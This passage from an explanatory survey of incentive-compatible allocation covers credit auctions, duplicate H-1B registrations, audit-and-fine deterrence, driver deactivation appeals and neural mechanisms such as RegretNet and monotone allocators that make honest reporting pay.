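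The guarantee works because the other labs have limited credits. Suppose they request the telescope every night to crowd out the honest lab. They run out of credits after about 395 nights, during which the honest lab wins only about 25. The honest lab then has no competition and can use its remaining credits for about 148 more nights. In total, it gets about 173 of its best 250 nights, or 69%.

No guarantee that holds for every number of labs can be much higher than 62.5%. Suppose many equal labs each want the telescope only on a random set of nights as large as their fair share. Some of their choices overlap, and nobody wants it on about 37% of nights, so even a planner who knew which nights each lab wanted could give the labs only about 63% of their ideals. Earlier auctions with credits guaranteed 59%, and Lin and colleagues note that such auctions can't exceed 60% if labs follow simple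 strategies.

The guarantee protects honest labs, but it does not make the mechanism strategy-proof. If every lab requests only its best nights, they all have credits left at the end, so each could gain by making more requests. Raising the price by about 2% fixes this when the labs have equal shares. Honest requests then form an approximate equilibrium in which each lab gets at least 63% of its ideal, while the guarantee against hostile labs falls slightly, to about 61%. Both results assume that a lab's values are independent from night to night and unrelated to those of other labs, so labs that all want to observe the same comet would do worse.

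### Why exaggeration does most harm at intermediate scarcity

Credits work for users who return many times, but a clinic in an emergency may make only one request. In the simulations by Salamat and colleagues, strategic requests did the most harm when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful. A small example shows why. Two clinics each need 10 boxes of masks, and a planner visits them in turn. The planner expects the second clinic to need 10, but believes that the first could need anything up to 100. To meet the same share of each clinic's need, the planner responds to a request for $r$ boxes from a stock of $S$ by giving the first clinic

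$$\frac{S\,r}{r+10}$$

boxes and keeping the rest for the second. The first clinic asks for whatever gets it closest to 10 boxes.

| Stock | Each clinic's boxes if honest | Boxes if the first exaggerates | Worst-off clinic's share of need | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 and 0.2 | falls from 10% to 2% | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.1 and 0.9 | falls from 50% to 9% | 41 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 and 5 | falls from 75% to 50% | 25 |
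| 20 | 10 | 10 and 10 | stays at 100% | 0 |

With only two boxes to share, the first clinic gains less than one extra box even if it exaggerates extremely, and the second clinic had little to lose. The loss is largest when there is enough stock to be worth taking but not enough to satisfy both clinics.

Salamat and colleagues proved that every rule in their model that makes honesty the best policy works like a menu. The planner chooses which amounts to offer, and each recipient gets the one it likes best given its true need. A cap offers every amount up to a limit, but a menu with a gap can be better. In one example, the planner has 0.45 units, where 1 is the largest possible need, and the best cap, about 0.17, gives a fairness score of 0.35. Offering any amount up to 0.071, or else exactly 0.176, raises the score to 0.37. Getting more than they need is very bad for recipients in this example,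 so most of those with needs in the gap choose the smaller amount, which leaves more for the next recipient.

Even the best rule that keeps recipients honest recovers only part of the fairness lost to strategic requests. When surplus was only a slight burden, the rule raised the fairness score by an average of 12.0 points out of 100 if needs varied little, and 7.9 if they varied a lot. To keep recipients honest, the planner sometimes has to give them more than they need, which does more harm when a later recipient might need a great deal.

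On a computing cluster, holding idle processors may be no burden to a team. A cap still gives teams no reason to exaggerate their needs, but a team that needs less than the cap also loses nothing by requesting the full amount and leaving machines idle. Even a small charge in credits for unused machines would give it a reason to request only what it needs.

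## False identities, audits and penalties

A cap limits what one account can request, but a team that opens two accounts can request twice as much. Strategy-proofness has the same gap, because it ensures that a user can't gain by misreporting through one account but doesn't stop the user from opening another.

If ten people enter a lottery for one place, each has a 10% chance. Someone with a single account can't manipulate the lottery, because entrants don't report anything they could lie about. But if one person enters five times, there are fourteen entries, and that person's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%, while each other person's falls to about 7%. If the others also enter five times, everyone is back at 10% and has wasted effort on the extra entries.

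More elaborate rules are also vulnerable to false identities. In the earlier example of a cluster with 40 processors and 80 gigabytes of memory, dominant resource fairness gave teams A and B ten tasks each. If A registers as two teams, the rule divides the cluster among three teams, so A runs 11.4 tasks in total and B only 5.7.

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, a user with two accounts can sometimes win without paying. Suppose teams P and Q compete for two slots, and neither has any use for just one. P values the pair at 10 and Q at 8. If both bid honestly, P wins and pays 8. But Q could open two accounts that each bid 10 for one slot and together outbid P. Each account pays only for the harm it does to the other bidders. Judged by their bids, the others get a total value of 10 whether or not the account takes part, so it pays nothing. Q gets both slots, and true welfare falls from 10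 to 8.

An allocator can discourage extra entries by charging for every entry. Suppose ten people enter a lottery for a place worth 1,000. A second entry raises one person's chance from 1/10 to 2/11, which is worth about 82, so the charge would have to be more than 82. Honest entrants would pay it too, and would lose most of the 100 that their single entry is worth. The alternative is to check that every entrant is a different person.

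### The H-1B lottery

American employers use H-1B visas to hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Since 2020, employers have first had to register each worker online. When there were too many registrations, the immigration agency USCIS selected some at random, and only employers with a selected registration could apply for a visa.

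Several employers could legally register the same worker if each had a real job to offer, but employers could also work together to register someone repeatedly just to improve the odds. In the H-1B lottery for fiscal year 2021, 700 workers had at least five registrations, according to government figures reported by the National Law Review. Two years later, 9,155 did, and the highest number for one person had risen from 18 to 83. *Proposed rule to modernize H-1B program posted for inspection*, from the law firm BAL, noted that more than half of recent registrations were for workers who had more than one. These figures include legal duplicates, so they don't show how many of the jobs were real.

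The $10 registration fee was too low to discourage duplicates. If each registration has a 25% chance of selection, a second one raises a worker's chance to about 44%. The increase is worth $10 to anyone who values the visa at more than about $53.

In March 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees USCIS, switched from drawing registrations to drawing workers. Under DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), each worker enters the draw once, however many employers register them. If USCIS draws a worker, all of those employers may apply. Employers must give the worker's passport details, and no worker may be entered under two passports.

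| Fiscal year | Registrations | How USCIS selects |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 780,884 | By registration |
| 2025 | 470,342 | By worker |
| 2026 | 343,981 | By worker |
| 2027 | 211,600 | By worker, weighted by wage level |

The 2024 figure, from DHS, includes ineligible registrations, so the table slightly overstates the fall from 2024 to 2025. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026), and the 2027 figure comes from the immigration law firm Fragomen.

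The first fall was to be expected, because duplicates no longer improved anyone's odds. The later ones may have other causes. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) points to a rise in the registration fee to $215 and a new $100,000 fee for workers hired from abroad. The number of registrations can't show whether the remaining ones are honest, although USCIS said the latest drop showed that the days of abuse were over, as the Miami Herald reported. The newest selection rule also gives employers something else to misreport.

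### More entries for higher wages

Since February 2026, each worker has had one to four entries in the draw, depending on their wage level. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) defines four levels by comparing the offered wage with typical wages for the same occupation in the same area. If ten workers at the lowest level compete for one place, each has a 10% chance. If one moves to the top level, that worker's chance rises to 4/13, about 31%.

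DHS wants employers to respond by offering higher wages or more skilled jobs. In the first weighted lottery, only 17.7% of selected registrations were at the lowest wage level, and 71.5% of selected workers had advanced US degrees, up from 57% the year before. These figures don't measure how many employers raised pay.

An employer can also reach a higher level without paying more. It can classify the job under an occupation with lower typical wages, register it in a low-wage town and later move the worker to an expensive city, or offer a high hourly rate for a part-time job. Commenters on the proposal warned DHS about all three tactics.

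DHS replied that the visa application must match the registration, and that a job in several places counts at the lowest wage level that applies in any of them. USCIS can also reject a later application if it finds that the employer changed the terms in an attempt to improve its odds unfairly. But an employer may actually move a job to an area with lower wages and benefit from the higher wage level there. If the worker later moves back, USCIS has to judge whether the employer planned the return from the start.

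Another proposal, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every visa application under the annual limits. The fee would be due only after selection, so an employer could still register a worker cheaply and decide later whether to pay.

USCIS checks wage claims only after the draw, when a selected employer applies, and its officers make unannounced visits to some workplaces. Whether these checks deter false claims depends on how often USCIS detects them and how much an employer then loses.

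### When lying stops paying

The model in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) has an allocator that can audit only a limited number of applicants. A liar whom it catches loses the resource and pays a fine. Write $g$ for the gain from an undetected lie, $p$ for the probability of detection and $F$ for the fine. Lying does not pay if

$$pF > (1-p)\,g \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

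Suppose an applicant considers falsely claiming a benefit worth 1,000, and the fine if caught is 4,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the lie brings in 900 on average and costs 400 in fines, so it pays. With a 25% chance, it brings in 750 and costs 1,000. The break-even point is a 20% chance. Without a fine, lying would pay unless detection was certain, because an applicant who was caught would be no worse off than if they hadn't claimed.

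The probability in the formula is the chance of catching a lie, which may be lower than the chance of an audit. If audits miss half of the false claims they examine, the allocator has to audit 40% of claims to catch 20% of the false ones.

People who are entitled to part of the benefit are easier to deter. Someone entitled to 600 who claims 1,000 gains only 400 if the lie succeeds, but loses the 600 and pays the fine if caught. A detection rate of 8% is enough to make that lie unprofitable.

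Detecting one false account can also expose the others held by the same person. If the allocator has an independent 10% chance of detecting each of a person's five false accounts, it has a 41% chance of detecting at least one. If it can trace the others from that account, it can close all five.

### Many applicants and a limited number of audits

The condition treats the probability of detection as fixed. But if an agency can do only a limited number of audits, each additional lie makes the others less likely to be caught. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to audit many applicants when they settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. They assume this to be cautious, not because they expect applicants to conspire.

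In their worked example, with amounts multiplied by 100 here, half of the applicants are entitled to a low benefit of 100 and half to a high benefit of 200. A caught liar repays the 200 and pays a fine of 200. If the audit probability is $p$, an applicant entitled to the low benefit gets 100 by being honest and $200 - 400p$ on average by claiming the high benefit. Everyone therefore claims the high benefit when the audit probability is below 25%, and everyone is honest when it is above 25%. At exactly 25%, lying and honesty pay equally well, so any mixture of the two is possible.

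At an audit rate of exactly 25%, the auditor's average result per applicant, after payments, penalties and audit costs, is 25 if everyone lies, but it rises to almost 188 just above that rate. Because audits cost money, the auditor does better the closer it gets to 25% from above, so there is no exact optimum. In practice, it should leave a small margin above 25%.

Now suppose there are 100 applicants and the auditor checks only claims for the high benefit. The table shows how, with a fixed number of audits, each of these claims is less likely to be checked as more applicants lie.

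| Applicants who lie | Claims for the high benefit | Audit probability with 20 audits | Audit probability with 26 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% | 52% |
| 30 | 80 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 50 | 100 | 20% | 26% |

With 20 audits, honesty is an equilibrium, because a single liar would face a risk of about 40%. But if everyone lies, the risk is only 20%, so universal lying is an equilibrium too. Unlike the airport drivers who switched off their apps together, applicants can reach it without an agreement, as long as each expects enough others to lie. Das and colleagues proved that with 25 audits or fewer, universal lying remains an equilibrium under any auditing policy. With 26, lying isn't worth the risk even if everyone does it.

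An agency that commits to auditing 26% of high claims will carry out only 13 audits if everyone is honest. It will find no fraud, and half of its capacity will seem unnecessary. If it cuts that capacity to save money, it makes it possible again for everyone to lie.

The agency also has to audit every kind of claim that is worth faking. Suppose there are benefits of 100, 200 and 300, and a caught liar loses 400 in total, including the benefit. If the agency audits just over half of the claims for 300 but only 10% of those for 200, a person entitled to 100 can expect 160 by claiming 200. To remove that incentive, the agency has to audit more than 25% of the claims for 200. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding nearly optimal audit rates for many levels of benefit, and another for learning good rates over time when the agency doesn't know how many people are entitled to each.

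They also proved that a higher penalty never makes the best achievable result worse, because the auditor can deter the same lies with fewer audits. The proof relies on audits never finding against an honest person.

### The cost of errors

Suppose audits catch every lie but wrongly find against 5% of the honest people they check. There are 10,000 honest claimants, each entitled to a benefit of 1,000. The table shows what happens if the allocator audits just enough to deter people who are entitled to nothing.

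| Fine | Share of claims audited | Honest people penalised | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67% | 333 | 1,500 | 500,000 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

Higher fines reduce the number of audits, but honest people lose the same amount in total, spread over fewer of them. A poor family that loses 10,000 could lose its home, so the high fine probably reduces welfare more than the table shows.

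Errors also weaken deterrence when honest users risk the same penalty as cheats. If $q$ is the chance that an honest user is penalised by mistake, cheating stops paying only when

$$(p-q)\,F > (1-p)\,g$$

If cheating gains someone 1,000 and the fine is 4,000, a 5% risk of a mistaken penalty raises the share of cheats the allocator has to catch from 20% to 24%.

When cheating is rare, an automated check can flag more honest people than cheaters. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 drivers fake their location. The check catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest drivers, which is 99 people. If the company removes everyone flagged, more than half of those it removes are honest. It could instead have a person investigate each case first. Das and colleagues describe a similar use of AI in public benefits, where it would select a limited number of applicants for people to audit.

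### Drivers who lose their accounts

The penalty for a ride-hailing driver is often losing the account, and with it the job. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) examines these deactivations in Seattle, which in 2021 became the first place in the United States to give drivers a legal right to challenge them. About 80% of drivers who received help from the Drivers Union through the city's resolution centre got their accounts back, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*.

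This figure covers only drivers whom the union helped, though later accounts sometimes describe it as the share of removals that companies overturn on appeal. Those drivers may have had stronger cases than drivers who never sought help, so the share of all removals that were wrong may be lower than 80%. The figure also isn't specific to fraud, since companies remove drivers over safety complaints and background checks too. Still, many removals were overturned when someone who knew the process challenged them.

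In New York, reported success rates for deactivation appeals vary even more by source. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a survey by the legal group AALDEF in which 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed reported no success. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process there, replied that it had won reinstatement in 90% of the cases it opened, for more than 4,000 drivers in a year. The survey may have attracted drivers with complaints, and the guild may not open a case for everyone who asks.

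Even a successful appeal can take longer than most drivers could wait without other income. In Seattle, drivers who got their accounts back had been suspended for a median of 111 days. When a company provided no earnings records, the city's rules set compensation at $200 a day, which would come to $22,200 for a suspension of that length.

### Notice, appeal and proof

In 2022, Washington State passed a law extending Seattle's protections for drivers across the state. The law requires notice, so that drivers know the accusation and can answer it, as well as an appeals process and a panel with a neutral member. The panel can award back pay, which helps drivers who win and gives companies a financial reason to check the evidence before they remove someone. The first agreement under the law covers about 35,000 Uber drivers, according to Washington L&I's *Uber drivers in Washington state gain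 appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*.

But the law leaves a large gap for drivers accused of cheating. Washington L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* lists removals that drivers cannot appeal under this process, including those related to an allegation of deliberate fraud. A driver whose phone reported the wrong location because of a fault could therefore lose the right to appeal if the company alleges fraud. Companies understandably want to act quickly against real fraud, but they could suspend an account at once and still allow an appeal afterwards.

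Appeals also require records, and the company holds most of them. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how union staff in Washington State collected drivers' past earnings from screenshots and copied them into spreadsheets to calculate lost pay. A tool built for the union could cut the time needed to prepare a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. But security warnings from the platforms frightened off some drivers when they tried to connect their accounts. Language can be another obstacle. The labour news site The Stand reported that English was not the first language of 83% of the drivers surveyed for the Seattle study.

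The same audit can therefore be a much greater risk for some honest people than for others. With the benefit of 1,000, a fine of 4,000 and audits of 20% of claims, someone with good records who fails to prove an honest claim in 1% of audits loses 10 on average. Someone who moves often, works for cash or struggles with the forms might fail in 20% of audits and lose 200 on average, a fifth of the benefit. Some people in that position will not apply.

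Accepting other kinds of proof reduces this unfairness. DHS originally proposed requiring every worker in the H-1B lottery to have a valid passport. After commenters pointed out that refugees and stateless people often can't get one, DHS agreed to accept other valid travel documents. The rule still ties each worker to a single document, so the exception doesn't let anyone enter twice.

An allocator could also treat missing documents as a reason to look for other evidence, and fine people only when it can show that they lied. This protects honest people with poor records, but liars will then say that they have lost their documents. If that excuse always spared them the fine, they would risk losing only a benefit they weren't entitled to, so they would again have a reason to lie. The allocator therefore has to investigate such cases often enough to prove that some of them lied, for example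 by contacting employers or landlords itself.

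## Training an allocator that rewards honest reports

No document shows how much a computing job is worth to its owner, so an auditor can't check that value the way they can check a passport or a wage. A provider that trains an allocator to divide machine time therefore has to give owners a reason to report it honestly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train an allocator to reward honest reports. The allocator makes decisions, gets a reward for each one, and gradually adjusts its rule to collect more reward. The provider would like to use each job's true value as the reward, but has only the reported value. Suppose an allocator has learned from honest data to accept jobs worth at least 2 per machine-hour, and the provider charges nothing. The owner of a job that needs six machine-hours and is worth 6 claims that it is worth 12, and the allocator accepts it. The training records show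 a reward of 12, so the decision looks like a success. Further training on such data makes the allocator better at picking out high claims, whatever the jobs are worth.

Adding a price may not be enough, because an ordinary neural network can respond to reports irregularly. It might accept a job reported at 8, reject it at 10 and accept it again at 12. If the price is below 8, an owner whose job is worth 10 gains by reporting 8. Dehghan and colleagues trained two networks without full safeguards and searched for profitable lies at various points during training. At the worst point, owners could gain by lying in 43% of the situations checked when the network had no restrictions, and in 29% when its only restriction was that a higher reported value could never hurt a job's chances.

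### Penalising the gain from lying

An early remedy was to measure how much users could gain by lying and penalise the network for that gain during training. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) used this method to design auctions that maximise revenue. Economists had solved that problem for a single item in 1981, but had found few solutions for several items.

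Their system, RegretNet, consists of two neural networks that take everyone's bids as input. One computes each bidder's chance of getting each item, and the other computes the payments. A bidder never pays more than the reported value of what they expect to get, so honest bidders can't lose by taking part.

A bidder's regret is the most they could gain by lying when the others' reports stay the same. RegretNet uses the average over many possible sets of values:

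$$\text{rgt}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\hat v_i} U_i(\hat v_i, v_i) - U_i(v_i, v_i)\right]$$

Here $U_i(\hat v_i, v_i)$ is the benefit, after payment, to a bidder whose true value is $v_i$ and who reports $\hat v_i$. For example, suppose a bidder values an item at 8, a rival bids 5, and the winner pays their own bid. The bidder would gain nothing by honestly bidding 8 and almost 3 by bidding just above 5, so the regret is about 3. If the winner paid the rival's bid instead, the regret would be zero.

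During training, RegretNet minimises

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\text{rgt}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \text{rgt}_i\Big)^2$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ rise as long as some regret remains, so the same amount of regret adds a larger penalty as training continues. To estimate the regret, the training program starts with a false bid for each bidder and changes it 25 times, each time in the direction that most increases that bidder's benefit. It then adjusts the networks to make the resulting false bids less profitable and repeats the process with new bidders.

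RegretNet came close to nearly all the known best auctions for several items. In one case with a single bidder and two items, it raised 0.554 in revenue, compared with 0.550 for the best strategy-proof auction. It exceeded that limit only because bidders could still gain slightly by lying. The average measured gain, called regret, was below 0.001. An older method, linear programming, took 69 hours on a problem with two bidders and three items, even with only five possible values per item. RegretNet took about nine hours and left less regret.

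### Why a low measured regret is no proof

A search for lies can show that a mechanism is manipulable, but not that it is safe, because the search may miss a more profitable lie. In the example with a rival bid of 5, a search that starts from a bid of 7 lowers it step by step and finds the gain. A search that starts from 4 stops there, because small changes make no difference, and estimates the gain from lying as zero. With ten items, a search can get stuck in far more places.

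*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such searches miss. It re-examined RegretNet and several successors, including ALGnet, which trains the auction against a second network that looks for lies, and RegretFormer, introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022). The researchers first varied the report on one item at a time, then used the best lies as starting points for a fuller search. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, with each item worth 0.5 to a bidder on average.

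| System | Regret by its original test | Regret on re-testing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original test held up, probably because it tried 1,000 starting points for each bidder. RegretFormer's test used only one. RegretFormer's revenue looks much higher than the others', but You and colleagues conclude that the extra revenue probably comes from giving up honest bidding. If real bidders exploited the available lies, the auction might not raise that revenue. ALGnet's original test missed even some lies about a single item, since one such lie gained more than the total regret the test had found.

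A low average gain from lying also doesn't show that a mechanism is approximately strategy-proof, because a few users may still gain a lot. Dütting and colleagues proved that a low average on a large sample carries over to new bidders from the same population, but they assumed that the search had found each bidder's best lie.

Regret also doesn't measure how good an allocator is. A lottery that ignores all reports has zero regret. Dehghan and colleagues' unrestricted network ended up accepting every job that fitted and charging nothing. Lying no longer helped, but the network had stopped choosing between jobs.

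### Verification and menus

Verification can replace the search for a bidder's best lie with an exact calculation. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) modified RegretNet so that its output was made up of flat pieces, which let standard optimisation software find the best possible lie. Ordinary searches found only about 60% to 80% of the true average regret. Most gains from lying were small, but a few bidders could gain about 0.1 when the most anyone could get from the auction was 2.

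Each of these calculations certifies the auction for only one set of true values. A calculation took 161 seconds on average with two bidders and three items, and more items generally made it slower. More recent work has verified whole auctions. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions* gives times of 21 to 100 minutes for one group of ten auctions, and *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) found that all the RegretNet auctions in its results were fully strategy-proof.

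*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) takes another approach, training a network to offer each bidder a menu of bundles and prices. The menu depends only on the other bidders' reports, and the bidder gets whichever option is best according to their own report. Lying can't change the menu, so it can't get them a better option than an honest report would.

Two bidders may choose the same item. Giving each of them half would bring back the incentive to lie, because a bidder's report affects what the others choose and so would affect its own share. GemNet instead penalises conflicts during training, then raises some prices after training until no conflicting choices remain. It checks a grid of possible values and leaves a safety margin large enough to cover the values in between. The resulting auction is exactly strategy-proof, and in tests with up to eight bidders and ten items it raised only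 slightly less revenue than RegretNet.

Another approach starts with a family of rules that are always strategy-proof and learns only their settings. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) does this with variations on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule that give some bidders or allocations extra weight. The drawback is that the best auction may lie outside the family. All of these systems also sell everything at once.

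### A network that is monotone by construction

Dehghan and colleagues' October 2026 mechanism is designed for jobs that arrive one at a time. The allocator's inputs are the owner's report of the job's value, duration and demand for each type of machine, along with the current time and how long each machine will remain busy. From these, a neural network estimates $\Delta$, the total value the provider can expect from now on if it accepts the job, minus the total if it rejects it. The allocator accepts the job when $\Delta$ is zero or more.

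The network is monotone, so $\Delta$ never falls when the reported value rises or the reported job gets smaller. To achieve this, the network first reverses the scales for duration and demand, so that a higher number always means a less burdensome job. It then combines simple linear formulas in which every weight on a reported quantity is positive, taking maximums within groups of formulas and the minimum across groups. Since each formula rises with the reported value, so does any maximum or minimum of them. For a job with a given duration and demand, a tiny version might be

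$$\Delta(v) = \min\{\max(v-8,\ 0.5v-2),\ v-5\}$$

The first group reaches zero at a value of 4 and the second at 5, so the allocator accepts the job at values of 5 or more. Training can move these lines and change their slopes, but can't make them slope downwards. The real network uses smoothed versions of the maximum and minimum, which are easier to train. The weights on time and on busy machines can have either sign, because owners don't report these inputs.

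With this design, the pattern holds for every possible report after every training step. A penalty for breaking the pattern would be weaker, since it would affect only the reports that came up during training.

### Computing the payment

An accepted owner pays the critical payment, which is 5 in the tiny version. The smoothed network has no simple formula for this threshold, so the mechanism finds it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the highest possible value is 24, then 25 halvings locate it to within a millionth. The search doesn't use the owner's reported value, so the owner can't influence the price by changing it.

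Rounding errors could still create small opportunities to lie. The software therefore calculates a range that is certain to contain the exact value of $\Delta$, and uses more digits if the range includes both positive and negative numbers. It also adds a tiny amount to the price for each extra unit of time or machinery, so rounding never makes a larger job cheaper than a smaller one.

The table shows why the monotone network and the payment together make honest reporting the owner's best choice. The owner's job needs one machine for six hours and is worth 10 to them. The critical payment is 5 for a four-hour job, 7 for six hours and 9 for eight.

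| Report | Decision and price | Owner's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Value 10, six hours (honest) | accepted, pays 7 | 3 |
| Value 20, six hours | accepted, pays 7 | 3 |
| Value 6, six hours | rejected | 0 |
| Value 10, eight hours | accepted, pays 9 | 1 |
| Value 10, four hours | accepted, pays 5, job doesn't finish | −5 |

If the job were worth only 6, an honest owner would get nothing, but one who claimed 10 would pay 7 and lose 1. Monotonicity stops the eight-hour price from falling below the six-hour price. Without it, an owner could save money by asking for time they didn't need.

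The proof applies to any settings of the network, so even if a poorly trained allocator accepts the wrong jobs, owners can't gain by lying to it.

### Two pairs of resources

An earlier strategy-proof learner, by Stein and colleagues (2020), used a linear rule, which adds up weighted inputs. A linear rule is easy to keep monotone, but it can't handle some simple situations.

Suppose a provider has four types of machine. Valuable job A needs types 1 and 2 together, and valuable job B needs types 3 and 4. Low-value job C needs only type 1, and low-value job D needs only type 4. Types 1 and 4 are free. If type 2 is busy, the provider loses little by giving type 1 to job C, because job A couldn't run anyway. If type 2 is free, keeping type 1 for job A is often better. Likewise, whether to give type 4 to job D depends on whether type 3 is free.

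| Busy machines | Job C | Job D |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 only | accept | reject |
| Type 3 only | reject | accept |

A linear rule gives each job a starting score, then adds $a$ if type 2 is busy and $b$ if type 3 is busy, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every job. Accepting job C in the first row and rejecting it in the second requires $a$ to be larger than $b$. Doing the opposite for job D requires $b$ to be larger than $a$, so no choice of weights can do both. The neural network can, because the effect of a busy machine on its decision can depend on what the job needs.

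### Results

Dehghan and colleagues simulated this situation and four others. They compared each rule's total value with an upper bound calculated by a planner that knew every future job. In the two-pair simulation, this bound may be unreachable because the planner could accept fractions of jobs. The hand-written rules have an advantage because their settings were the best ones for the same simulated jobs used to score them.

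| Simulation | Neural network | Linear learner | First-come, first-served | Best hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% | 97.3% |
| One valuable job among cheap ones | 94.2% | 99.2% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Rare valuable jobs | 91.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 96.0% |
| Jobs of many sizes | 81.2% | 79.2% | 77.0% | 82.1% |
| Single and joint demands | 95.3% | 95.9% | 74.1% | 95.6% |

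The network closed about two-thirds of the linear learner's gap in the two-pair simulation, which was built around the problem that linear rules can't solve. The linear learner won two of the other four comparisons. It also trained in under a minute for the two-pair case, while the network took six and a half hours. A provider would therefore do well to try a linear rule first and use the network only if its resources interact as they do in the two-pair simulation.

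The network served about 44% of each of the four job types, so it didn't achieve its result by neglecting cheap jobs. The comparison network that was monotone only in value almost completely excluded one cheap type in four of its five training runs.

The network's payments are less attractive to users. In the two-pair simulation, owners paid more than 94% of the value of their completed jobs, compared with about a third under the linear learner. Dehghan and colleagues count this revenue in the network's favour, and it doesn't change true welfare because the money only moves from owners to the provider. Training on total value alone doesn't determine how that value is divided between them. Every valuable job was worth exactly 24, so thresholds of 10 and 23 would accept the same jobs. A provider that wants its users to benefit has to consider prices as well as allocations.

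### Learning from a teacher

The provider can avoid most of the training time by having the network imitate an existing rule. That rule doesn't need to be strategy-proof, because the provider discards it before real owners submit any jobs. The honesty guarantee comes from the network's structure and the payment.

One teacher was a hand-written rule that accepted a cheap job if the partner machine was busy or if plenty of the job's own machines were free. A network that imitated it reached 97.5% of the upper bound after 261 seconds of training, about 89 times faster than reinforcement learning. That excludes the time needed to find a good hand-written rule, which may not be possible for a more complicated system.

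The other teacher was a planner that did not need such a rule. For each job, it drew three forecasts of the next 24 arrivals and calculated the best schedule with and without the job. Imitating it took 386 seconds and reached 97.3%. But in the simulation with rare valuable jobs, the network that imitated the planner reached 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for reinforcement learning.

### What the guarantee assumes

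The mechanism relies on payments, so it doesn't suit a school district or a research group whose members have no money to spend on machine time. It also relies on several assumptions about owners.

The provider must observe when each job arrives. Otherwise, if the price is 7 at noon but falls to 4 at one o'clock, when other jobs finish, an owner who can wait will hold the job until one and pretend it has just arrived. Dehghan and colleagues plan to address this in later work.

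The incentive to report honestly depends on owners getting no value from partial service. In the earlier table, an owner who reported four hours instead of six lost out because the job didn't finish. But if the first four hours produced results worth 9, the owner would pay 5 and keep 4, more than the 3 from an honest report. Many real jobs save their progress, so this assumption could easily fail.

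Each owner must also use the mechanism only once. An owner who returns every day may lie and accept a loss now to lower later prices, as bidders in repeated auctions can. One-time owners don't have this reason to lie, even if the provider keeps retraining the network on past reports.

As with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the guarantee doesn't cover collusion. An owner could pay an earlier owner to withdraw a job, which would free machines and might lower the price.

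### Looking for manipulation with simulated users

A provider can look for such problems before deployment by letting simulated users learn to exploit the system. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) did this for taxes. Its simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A planner set tax rates for each of ten simulated years and divided the revenue equally among the workers. Reinforcement learning trained the workers to increase their own benefit and the planner to improve social welfare.

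High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, although nobody had programmed them to. This saves tax when rates fall as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 20 and the uneven earner pays 50. Consistent with this, the workers didn't alternate under a version of the US federal schedule, in which rates rise with income.

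The planner's taxes still worked better than the standard formula from economic theory, which doesn't account for such tactics. They improved the combined score for equality and productivity by 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. The planner had learned its rates while the workers were adapting to them, so the rates already reflected some of the manipulation.

Training both sides together can be unstable, because each keeps changing the problem the other must solve. In the first version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), the workers therefore practised without taxes before the planner began, and the maximum tax rate then rose gradually from 10% to 100%. Without such preparation, a designer could conclude that a rule is safe when the workers just haven't learned to exploit it yet.

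Simulated users also can't discover tactics that the simulation leaves out. These workers could change when they earned money, but they couldn't hide any of it because the tax applied to their actual income. As with regret, a profitable tactic reveals a weakness, but finding none proves little. Zheng and colleagues warn that their results aren't ready for use in real policy.

Simulation is most useful where a proof no longer applies. A computing provider could start with Dehghan and colleagues' mechanism, then add simulated owners who can delay their jobs, return every day, benefit from unfinished work or pay each other to withdraw. If the simulated owners learned to profit from any of these, the provider would know which assumption to worry about before real users discovered the same weakness.

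## Learning what many people want when they exaggerate

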